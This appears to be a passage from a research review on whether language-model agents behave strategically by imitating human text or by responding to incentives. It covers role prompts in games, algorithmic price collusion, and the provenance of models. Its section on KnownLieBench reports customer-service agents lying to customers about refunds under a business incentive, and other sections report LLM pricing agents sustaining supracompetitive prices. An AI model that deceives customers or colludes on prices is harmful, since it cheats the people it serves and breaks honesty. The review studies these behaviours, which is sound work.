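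However, removing the roles also changed the instructions. The numbered players were told to choose "based on the payoff information provided", and according to the appendix, prompts with visible payoffs included a request for a Nash equilibrium. The 90% may therefore reflect agents following an instruction. The role descriptions also mentioned consequences missing from the payoff table. For instance, the industrialist's description included a warning that scandals could invite harsh regulation, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to pollute less. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote another version of the roles with an instruction to let payoffs guide the final choice. Using that instruction in all four conditions would separate its effect from that of identity.

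The group result can also hide what individual agents did. All four had to choose the equilibrium action, so one activist who always campaigned would keep the rate at zero. If each agent independently followed the payoffs 80% of the time, all four would follow them in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. In one published transcript, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with both a role and a payoff table chose to pollute because polluting had the higher payoff. Results for each role would show whether identity affected every agent or only one or two.

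The last column of the table makes it doubtful that Qwen2.5-32B had become a payoff maximiser. Such an agent should also do well when green action pays, yet the groups reached equilibrium in only 16.6% of those runs. The green equilibrium may be harder to reach because agents have to anticipate one another. The words "strategic game" may also have led the model to play a ruthless character. The study is good evidence that a role description can outweigh stated payoffs in fairly small models, but much weaker evidence that agents maximise payoffs once the role is removed.

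### Lying for an incentive and lying on instruction

An agent that lies because its prompt tells it to is following an instruction, so its lie is little evidence of whether an incentive alone would lead it to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates instructed lies from incentive-driven ones with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. A customer-service agent deals with a simulated customer who may be owed something, such as a refund to a bank card. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the benchmark counts only the cases the model gets right, so a false denial cannot come from ignorance of the rule.

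In the incentive-only condition, the agent has a private business goal that favours the company but no instruction to lie. In the instructed condition, its prompt includes an instruction to deny the claim and give a false explanation. A third condition removes the conflict of interest to measure how often the model makes false claims without that incentive. The customer starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent, and a less trusting customer checks more of its claims.

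At low trust, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when it only had an incentive to lie and in 87.50% when told to. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.12% and 85.94%. The two models lied about equally often when told to, so ability cannot explain why DeepSeek lied nearly six times as often as Gemini under incentive alone. Some models refused in both conditions, and GPT-5.5 never lied in either. The contrast between Gemini and DeepSeek is large, but small differences between models mean little because each rate rests on at most 64 cases from eight series of linked conversations.

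The kinds of lies also differed. Agents with only an incentive were less likely than instructed agents to invent a policy, leave out relevant facts, pressure the customer or falsely claim that nothing more could be done, and slightly more likely to misstate facts. A detector built from instructed lies may therefore miss some incentive-driven ones. The difference does not show which lies the models copied from people, because the instructed prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, and the wider range of tactics may have come from those examples.

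Customers' trust had almost no effect on how often agents lied. Among the 11 models that lied most under incentive alone, the rate stayed near 38% at every level of trust, although the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. An agent that weighed its chances of success should lie more to a trusting customer. But the agents never saw the trust level and could only have inferred it from the conversation, so this is weak evidence that they weren't weighing their chances.

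The incentive-only rate shows that the agent lies without being told to. The agent could still be imitating human writing, which is full of companies that deny valid claims. The natural next step is to vary the size of the incentive, with refunds that cost the company $5, $50 or $500, and then reverse it by rewarding the agent for honouring valid claims. Results from one kind of lie may not apply to others, so each kind needs its own test. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.055.

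### What copying people looks like in the data

A positive control is a condition in which the experimenter knows the cause is present and can see its effect on the measurements. The auction study described earlier, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, provides one for imitation. In its direct-imitation condition, models continued a real person's record for 30 more rounds as that person would. In two other conditions, models could refer to the record but had to aim for profit, and the prompt for one of these also explained the optimal solution.

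The study measured resemblance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = maximum over x of |F_model(x) − F_human(x)|

where F(x) is the share of prices at or below x. It is 0 when two sets of prices have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The average distance from the matched person was about 0.62 by default and 0.31 under direct imitation. It was about 0.40 in both conditions that asked for profit, so the human record influenced the models even when their instructions gave them a different goal.

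Deliberate copying did not bring the distance to zero, and an experimenter should not expect it to, because two random samples of 30 prices from the same continuous distribution differ by about 0.22 on average. The distance of 0.31 is fairly close to that. Comparing the person's own earlier and later rounds would give a better baseline for each task.

The second measure was entropy,

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

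where P(x) is the share of rounds with price x. A seller who always sets one price has an entropy of 0 bits, and one who uses four prices equally often has 2 bits. By default, the models rarely exceeded 1.2 bits, and direct imitation roughly doubled their entropy. Only 25% of people fell below 2 bits, and some exceeded 4. In this task, copying a particular person therefore shows up as a much smaller distance together with more varied prices.

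Imitation learned in training could also produce low entropy, since a model that has learned the habits of many sellers might reproduce the typical one, with a human average and very little spread. A model can also behave very differently from people without optimising. With a single bidder, a reserve price of r earns r(1 − F(r)) on average, where F(r) is now the probability that the bidder values the item below r. For the lower of the study's two value distributions, F(r) = (r/100)^(1/3), and the best reserve is about 42, which earns 10.5 a round. GPT-4o's average reserve with one bidder was 2, which would earn about 1.5.

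Another clue is how prices respond when conditions change. In theory, the best reserve price in these auctions does not depend on the number of bidders. People kept raising theirs as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. The models made part of the same error, raising their prices between one and four bidders and then levelling off at 20 to 26.

### When the payoff is also a cue

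The main weakness of changing payoffs in a prompt is that a payoff written in words also cues a familiar story. For example, "You earn $50 for each refund you avoid" resembles many accounts of companies that cheat their customers, and a model could continue such an account without calculating anything. Reversing the incentive does not remove the problem, because human text also describes people who give up a habit once it becomes expensive. Several remedies make imitation a less likely explanation, but none rules it out.

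One test is to tell different stories about the same game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls two versions of a game payoff-equivalent if, after relabelling the actions, every combination of choices pays the same in both. The paper re-analyses a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari, using rates estimated from published charts. GPT-4, now an old model, cooperated in 0% of prisoner's dilemmas set in a business meeting and 98.7% of those set in a conversation between friends. The difference came from the story, since the payoffs were the same. But a model that ignores the game can also give the same answer to every version, so consistency across stories is evidence of optimisation only if the model's behaviour changes when the payoffs do.

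Unfamiliar units remove some of the associations that money carries. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) states its gambles in tokens with no outside value. It then repeats them, explaining that the final number of tokens determines how many extra processor cores the recipient will get, how strongly developers will steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person will receive. If choices change when only the meaning of a token changes, the model is responding to more than the odds and amounts. An invented unit may also make a published game harder to recognise, but researchers still need to check whether the model recognises it.

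Another remedy is to leave the payoffs out of the instructions, so that agents can learn them only from experience. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people and two older models choose between options A and B 100 times. After each choice, they saw what both options had paid. In one task, A always paid 0, while B paid 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10, an average loss of 0.1 per choice. People chose B 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, so both seemed to underestimate the rare loss.

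The models and people differed in the order of their choices. After a large loss, the models avoided B for one round and then mostly went back to it. People were least cautious three rounds after the loss and became more cautious again later. The rule of choosing whichever option gave more points last time matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how its history was presented, but only 67% of people's. Although the averages suggested imitation, the models seemed to be simply reacting to the latest result. That reaction was not optimal either, since B lost points on average.

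*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on gambles presented either as descriptions or as lists of past outcomes. Conversational models changed their choices considerably between the two formats. Reasoning models mostly stayed close to maximising the average payoff in both, which suggests that they were calculating rather than reacting to particular wording. However, the lists gave amounts of money in text, and the outcomes did not come from the models' own choices.

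Experimenters can also compare payoffs that are only described with payoffs that take effect. Foster's agents read about dollar prizes that nobody paid. In human lottery experiments by Holt and Laury, larger hypothetical prizes left people's caution unchanged, while larger real ones increased it. For a language model, a real payoff can be a consequence within the task, such as a lower score or fewer remaining turns. (Changing the reward used in training is a different intervention.)

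Whether an incentive changes the score or is only described in words seems to matter for models too. In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining task, where the penalty entered the score, incentives had about twice as much effect as instructions about honesty. In a public goods game that only restated the incentive in words, the instructions had about three times as much effect as the incentive. The two games differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would use both kinds of penalty in one game. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) found that motivational wording did not measurably change two models' answers, and argues that text is not an incentive unless it alters the available options or their payoffs.

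If behaviour stays the same when the payoff is removed, the payoff was probably not driving it. When *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) removed the payment scheme from its prompts, a GPT model's score for economically consistent choices under risk fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may choose consistently whenever a question looks like an economics problem.

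The design of *Artificial Effort* (2026) could directly test whether models copy the human response to pay. It independently varies whether the model is offered money for each correct answer and whether it is asked to behave like a human. The models never receive any money. If the offer improves performance only when the model is asked to behave like a human, the most likely explanation is that the model is imitating how people respond to pay.

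## Comparing with agents that never read human text: automated pricing

A text-free agent is the closest thing in AI research to a separate lineage in biology. It starts from blank or random settings, and only rewards from the game change them. The separation is incomplete because people choose the learning rule, the reward and the possible moves, and those choices can unintentionally favour a trait. Pricing is the best-developed case because economists had studied text-free sellers for years before anyone put language models into the same market.

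Real sellers already use pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to set prices for about a third of Amazon's 1,600 top products by 2015. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose by 28% after both stations adopted pricing software. Prices at stations without a local rival did not change, which suggests that the increase came from how the programs competed, but such data cannot show how they kept prices up.

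### The price-setting game

In the standard version, two sellers repeatedly choose prices at the same time. Calvano and colleagues (2020) used a demand formula that most later studies have kept. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents buying nothing. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are, and a smaller number would make buyers switch more readily. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1)q₁ per potential buyer.

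With 100 potential buyers, each seller earns 22.3 per period if both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and 33.7 if both charge the monopoly price of 1.92. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the one that cut its price earns about 41 and the other about 20. Each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the other, and if both keep doing so, they end up at 1.47.

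Researchers usually report where a market falls between these two outcomes with a profit index,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. In the GPT-5.2 experiment described at the start, Fish and colleagues measured an average profit of 27.19, against 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index is therefore 4.90/11.46, or 0.43.

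Some studies use prices instead of profits in the same formula, which can give a very different result. The average price in that experiment, 1.79, gives a price index of about 0.7. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the profit index would have been 0.89, so the low profit index means that many prices were far from the average. The profit index also falls when prices rise too far above the monopoly level, because buyers leave. A low or negative profit index therefore does not always mean that sellers are competing.

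### Sellers that learn by trial and error

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with one row for each situation it can face and one column for each price it can charge. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 allowed prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Each entry, Q, estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation, and the seller updates one entry per period:

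new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15, and δ is the weight on future profits, 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.34 and the highest entry in the next row is 6.00, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.00), or 5.16. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and these random choices become rarer until they effectively stop.

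Pairs of these sellers achieved about 85% of the possible gain in profit over competition. The result became a landmark for competition policy because the sellers also seemed to have discovered a strategy described in economics textbooks, in which each seller responds to a price cut with a price war, making cuts unprofitable. They had no text to copy it from, so this looked like a clear case of incentive-driven convergence.

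Other text-free learners behave differently. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive region in 20 of the 21 markets without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried too rarely to judge. Two UCB sellers, by contrast, kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, mostly moved towards competitive prices, both in this market and in one with differentiated products. An experimenter who asks what "any optimiser" would do can therefore get opposite answers depending on which optimiser serves as the control.

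### Language-model sellers

Fish and colleagues did not give their language-model sellers the demand formula, and they first tested whether each model could price competently with no rival. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, while four other models of the time never did. The researchers then ran GPT-4 against itself 21 times under each of the two sets of instructions described earlier. These sellers reached high prices within 300 periods, whereas Q-learners typically need hundreds of thousands of periods or more. GPT-4's training must therefore have helped, but it could as easily have provided general skill with numbers and feedback as a habit copied from business writing.

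Prices averaged 1.69 under the instructions that mentioned selling more at a lower price, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price under the instructions that stressed profitability. A third version told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was still 1.69, even though a seller that cares less about the future has more reason to undercut, and the agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans. The instruction didn't specify how much to discount the future, so an optimiser might not have changed its price much either.

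The result also depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the profitability instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the other instructions, where the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then deducted expected legal damages that grew with the overcharge. This brought prices under the profitability instructions close to the competitive level and left no statistically significant difference between the two sets of instructions. A warning in the prompt had a weaker effect. The sellers evidently respond to payoffs as well as to wording, but a language model might also respond this way because it had read about antitrust fines.

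Varying how much the sellers value future profit gives a sharper test of whether they are optimising. Keppo and colleagues told some agents to ignore future profit. Agents built on an open DeepSeek model then charged 1.47, as the theory predicts, while patient agents built on the same model charged 1.80. With GPT-5-mini, prices changed in the right direction but by much too much. Its short-sighted sellers charged 1.05 and its patient ones 2.31, well above the monopoly price. With 100 buyers, two sellers would each earn about 2 if both charged 1.05 and about 24 if both charged 2.31, compared with 22.3 each under plain competition. This looks more like acting out a ruthless or a patient seller than calculating the best price, although the agents also had to learn the demand for themselves.

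Evidence that language-model sellers punish price cuts is fairly weak. Fish and colleagues measured how each GPT-4 seller's price followed its rival's previous price. Under the profitability instructions, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's next price was about 0.01 lower. A lasting cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the seller's price by only about 0.02. Under the other instructions, the immediate response was a fifth as large. Following a rival's price down fits a reward-and-punishment strategy, but responses this small would hardly deter a rival from undercutting. However, the estimates come mostly from ordinary price fluctuations, and sellers might react more strongly to a large, obvious cut.

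### The forced price-cut test

A high price can persist because sellers expect retaliation if they undercut, or because they have never found out that undercutting pays. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learners can get stuck at a high price for the second reason. Suppose every entry in both sellers' tables starts at zero, and both happen to charge the same high price throughout their experimental phase. The estimate for that price rises above zero, while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero because neither seller has tried it. Once the experiments stop, both keep charging the high price, though neither has ever punished the other.

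The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during the experimental phase can decide which price persists. Chica and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of this lock-in counts only the case in which every seller charges the same price in every experimental period, so it proves that lock-in can happen but not that it is common.

To look for punishment, researchers use a forced price cut:

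1. They train a pair of sellers until prices settle, then switch off learning and random experiments.
2. They force one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period.
3. They let both sellers choose freely again and record their prices.
4. They compare the first seller's total profit, with later profit discounted, to what it would have earned without the cut.

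When one agent cuts its price, the pattern looks like punishment if the rival cuts its price too, both prices then recover, and the first cut loses money overall. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) reproduced this pattern with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The first cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. When the researchers added several controls, the punishment interpretation did not hold up.

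One control forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. This does not harm the rival, yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered as before. Some punishment strategies in economic theory respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this result alone is not decisive.

The recovery has a simpler explanation. With learning switched off, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair, so the sellers follow a fixed route from any starting point until they reach a steady price or a repeating cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same steady price or cycle, so those sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even pairs of sellers with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier price 70% of the time.

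Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also re-matched sellers that had trained in separate runs. The price index fell 80%, from 0.669 between original partners to 0.134 between new ones. It fell just as far when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. A general strategy for sustaining high prices should have worked with such similar partners, so the sellers had learned behaviour specific to their original pair. Calvano and colleagues had already found a similar collapse when they re-matched their sellers and let them keep learning, though coordination partly recovered after tens of thousands of further periods.

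The threat also failed to deter the most profitable deviation. For each seller, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best pricing plan against its partner's fixed table. That plan would have earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's actual behaviour. In five pairs trained by a procedure closer to the original one, the gain was 10.4%.

Some of this evidence overlaps. For example, 77% of the sellers quickly undercut a scripted opponent that started with a high price and would answer any cut by charging the competitive price for ever. But this opponent was also new to the sellers, so the test partly repeats the re-matching result. Q-learners also don't calculate perfect plans, and the simplest deviation, a single-period price cut, was unprofitable. The sellers therefore seem to deter a naive price cut, but not because they have learned a general rule for punishing rivals.

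These findings make Q-learners harder to use as a control, since many of these sellers kept prices high partly because they never discovered a more profitable plan. With training time held fixed, the price index also fell as the number of available prices grew, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. A language model can usually choose any price to the cent, and 50 prices over this range are about a cent apart, so the usual 15-price learner is a poor match for it.

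An experimenter can adapt the same test to language models by resetting a finished run, as Fish and colleagues did when they replaced agents' plans, and substituting a price cut in one copy and a price rise in another. Because language models answer with some randomness, the experimenter would need to repeat each version many times and compare the results with unaltered copies. The response to the cut would count as punishment only if it were clearly stronger than the response to the rise.

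### Mixed markets

If a language model and a Q-learner had learned the same general strategy, they might be able to keep prices high together. Keppo and colleagues tested such pairs, counting prices as settled when the two sellers stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. Two patient language-model agents reached sustained collusion in all ten runs, after 195.1 rounds on average, at a price 22% above the competitive level. When a language model was paired with a Q-learner, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower final price averaged 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner's table was frozen and 8% above it if the Q-learner kept learning.

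Keppo and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms cannot interpret each other's signals. But the Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner, so the language model was a new opponent. The index of 0.134 for re-matched Q-learners corresponds to a price about 4% above the competitive level, close to the result for the frozen mixed pair. The failure may therefore have little to do with language models. A Q-learner that is still learning might also need far more than 1,000 rounds to adapt to a new opponent. The comparison should have included two Q-learners from separate training runs, in the same market and for the same number of rounds.

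Language models also differ greatly from one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers into each market, using inexpensive models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the table shows a selection.

| Sellers in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
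|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets did badly because prices drifted far above the monopoly level, not because the sellers competed. Mixing models did not reliably lower the index. Markets that included Gemini tended to do better than the average of their component models, though the evidence for any single two-model combination is weak. The question of how far models trained on much the same text provide independent evidence belongs with the comparison of training histories.

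The opening prices are the most useful clue to what drives the sellers' pricing. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. The sellers had no sales or profits to respond to yet, so these prices must have come from the prompt and from habits acquired in training. The prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5 and gave a cost of 1. The midpoint of the allowed range is 2.50. The Gemini price of 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the maximum, and is also the textbook monopoly price if demand falls linearly to zero at 5. An experimenter could test these explanations by changing the maximum price, which should have little effect on a seller that learns from its profits.

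Four of the all-Gemini markets settled at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A seller guided by profit would have lowered its price, but the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. They may have been following a learned script about cooperation, or they may have kept repeating an earlier choice.

Lee also recorded how sellers responded when a rival newly undercut them. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own price in the next period about half the time. After that, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Claude sellers changed their price in only 3% of all later periods, so they were still responding to undercutting. But they did so too rarely for retaliation to be the main reason prices stayed high in these markets, which was largely that sellers had stopped adjusting them.

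### What the comparison establishes

Q-learners that charge high prices show that payoffs and a suitable learning process can produce this behaviour without human text. They do not show that incentives caused the language model's behaviour, since it may still have copied people. The two kinds of seller may also charge high prices for different reasons. For example, a Q-learner may do so because it never tried undercutting, and a language model because its training disposed it to avoid price wars.

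The likelihood ratio in favour of imitation can depend heavily on which text-free agents serve as the control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model copying human sellers would keep prices high in 90% of markets. If text-free agents do so in 85% of markets, the ratio is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence of imitation. If they do so in only 5%, the ratio is 18. Q-learners with 15 prices could produce something like the first result, and PPO something like the second. Experimenters should therefore choose several text-free learners in advance and report the results for all of them.

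PPO and language models also differ in their networks, their memory and how much practice they have had in the market, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human text either. Bichler and colleagues found that the information given to a language model can change what it appears to be doing. Agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their written plans when given raw histories that included the rival's prices, but in only 3–6% when given just summaries of their own results.

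For one set-up with summaries, Bichler and colleagues imitated the language model with a simple search rule. The rule favours prices that recently earned a profit, is cautious about higher ones and mostly repeats its previous choices. In runs not used to fit the rule, its final price differed from the language model's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. Nothing in the rule refers to how people set prices. The language model's caution could still have come from human text, but its behaviour in this set-up gives no particular reason to think so.

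None of these experiments includes a middle control, in which a network of the same type as the language model starts from random weights and trains only on the pricing game. The full comparison has four conditions.

| | No training on the game | Training on the game by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human text | An ordinary language-model seller | A language model with practice in the market |
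| Never trained on text | Essentially random prices | The missing control |

Comparing the two conditions in the right-hand column would show what earlier training on text adds when the network, reward and amount of practice are the same. Comparing the two in the top row would show what practice adds to a model already trained on text. PPO is the closest existing substitute for the missing control, but it uses a different network from the language models it plays against.

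The control is harder to build than it looks in the table. A network never trained on text cannot read a prompt, so it would need prices and profits as plain numbers, and the language model would have to receive them in the same form. Profit would also become a training reward instead of a payoff described in words. A large network might learn little beyond the habits of its training partner, so the experimenter should train several from different random starts and test them with agents they have not trained with as well as with their partners.

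If the network trained without text also learned to keep prices high, its design and the payoffs would be enough to produce that behaviour. If only the network trained on text did so, the text would have made a difference, though perhaps by teaching the network to learn quickly from a few examples rather than by giving it behaviour to imitate. To find out whether writing about business is responsible, the experimenter would have to remove only that writing from the training text.

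### Social dilemmas

Cooperation raises the same problem. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that had never read human text to play a video game called Gathering. Two players collected apples and could also fire a beam that removed the other player for a while. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. They had learned this behaviour from the rewards, though it might look to an observer like a human struggle over resources. If a language model became more aggressive under scarcity, that would therefore be little evidence that it was copying people.

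More recent work examines when text-free agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Chica and colleagues report that Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2025 that Q-learning can lead to a cooperative strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift" when both players share one table of value estimates. A player using this strategy repeats its last move if the result was good and switches if it was bad. The proof requires the initial estimates to be optimistic, so the payoffs alone do not guarantee cooperation. Dolgopolov showed in 2024 that, under one common way of experimenting, learners with no memory of past moves can cooperate only if they learn fast enough.

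The strategy an agent uses is more informative than how often it cooperates. The best-known strategy in popular writing about the game is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift differs from it in two situations. It cooperates after both players have defected, when tit for tat would defect, and it keeps defecting after exploiting a cooperator, when tit for tat would cooperate. An experimenter can put a language model in both situations and compare its next moves with those of learners that never read human text. If the learners consistently adopt win-stay, lose-shift under the same payoffs but the language model plays tit for tat, imitation becomes a more likely explanation, even if both cooperate equally often.

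## Comparing language models with different training histories

Suppose ten language models are tested in groups, and one agent takes charge in every group. The models may have learned this habit from the same source, so the results may not be ten independent confirmations. The strength of this evidence depends on the models' training lineages, meaning their histories of training text, parent models, distillation and later training.

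### Why ten models are not ten observations

Most developers begin with much the same public web text, often from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Many then fine-tune on the same public collections of example conversations. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, carries behaviour from one company's models to another's. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples, produced largely by its own models. The web now also contains much text written by language models, so a new model can pick up an older one's behaviour without any developer intending it.

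Distillation can pass traits between unrelated models, much as bacteria can take up genes from unrelated bacteria. A Llama model that DeepSeek has fine-tuned gets its initial weights from Meta and some of its later behaviour from DeepSeek, so a family tree that gives each model only one parent cannot show both sources.

Felsenstein's warning about related species can be turned into a rough count. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between the results of models i and j that comes from their shared history, with rᵢⱼ = 1 when i and j are the same model. The effective number of independent models is

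n_eff = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

In an invented example, four of the ten models belong to family A, three to family B and three to family C. If the correlation is 0.9 within families and 0 between them, the correlations add up to 31.6 and the effective number of models is 100/31.6, or about 3.2. A standard error that treats the ten models as independent is therefore too small by a factor of about 1.8. If shared web text raises the correlation between families to 0.2, the effective number drops to 2.2. If instead family C learned from a teacher in family A, and its models resemble A's as closely as they resemble one another, it drops to 1.9.

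### Estimating how closely models are related

Published training records are the best evidence of whether two models are related. The training text of a few model families, such as OLMo-2, is public, and the download pages of open models often name the parent model. Companies seldom disclose as much about closed models, so researchers have to infer how those models are related from the text they produce.

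Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics for this purpose. They treat a short passage of text as a gene and a model's possible continuations as the variants of that gene. In their main tests, they cut off 128 mathematical passages partway through and had each model continue each passage 32 times. For models that divide words into tokens differently, they compared only the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

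S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P(a|g) is the share of a model's answers that continue passage g with a, and each sum covers all passages and continuations. The distance between the models is −ln S. For example, suppose one model continues a passage with "the" 60% of the time and "a" 40%, while another splits evenly between them. Their similarity on that passage is 0.98 and their distance 0.02. A third model that writes "the" 10% of the time and "this" 90% has a similarity of 0.09 to the first, and a distance of 2.4.

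The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants whose developers had disclosed their parentage. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped models by family. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model close to one another. These models come from different developers but were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, so the method seems to detect shared training text as well as shared weights.

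The trees are easy to misread because the algorithm places every model at the tip of a branch, even when one is the parent of another. Chat services also add hidden text to the prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same passage. A more serious problem is that similar output can come from similar ability. Yax and colleagues found that their distances predicted benchmark scores even for model families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68. Two good models may continue a line of algebra identically because only one continuation is right, and the method would count the match as evidence that they are related.

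Shared mistakes are less open to this objection, because a shared wrong answer is harder to explain by competence than a shared right one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers. They cite earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than their error rates would predict. Some wrong answers are tempting to any solver, so they used the other 36 models to estimate how often a given pair would agree by chance.

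They also measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to 100 unrelated prompts together and separately. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared training data, and possibly distillation, explain why the models are so alike, but did not test this.

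### What 43 models share internally

Researchers who have the weights of several models can also compare the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that each network computes for an input. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) gave 43 models about 7,700 artificial sentences that differed in 12 features, such as the choice of verb and the type of relative clause. At each layer, they measured how well each feature predicted which sentences the network represented as far apart. These measurements gave each model a profile, and they then looked for what models with similar profiles had in common.

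The models came from ten families, ranged from about 100 million to 14 billion weights and used three kinds of architecture. Release date was the best predictor of similarity, followed by family. Size, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less, and the kind of architecture hardly mattered. In one example, a layer of Pythia-6.9B closely matched a layer of Mamba-790M, which has a different architecture and about a ninth as many weights. The Pythia layer was much less similar to a layer of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is closer to Pythia in both architecture and size. The researchers picked this example from the closest and most distant matches, so it is not typical. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a public text collection, which may explain the match.

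Testing a second size of model from the same family therefore adds little independent evidence, and a new architecture alone does not make a new lineage. The effect of release date is harder to interpret, because training methods, training text and the amount of model-written text on the web all changed over the same years. These profiles describe how models represent grammar, so two models with similar profiles could still set different prices.

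### Whether models converge on one representation

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. If so, models could become similar without copying the same sources.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and they rise as the networks' representations contain more numbers. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Brbić asks why two random models that have never processed any data should score above zero. Deeper networks also tend to get higher scores, because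 researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another. Networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 chances of a high score.

The remedy is to find out what score the same networks would get if nothing connected their inputs. The researchers had 1,024 images with matching texts. They shuffled the pairs, so that a picture of a car might go with a text about a church, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

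(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

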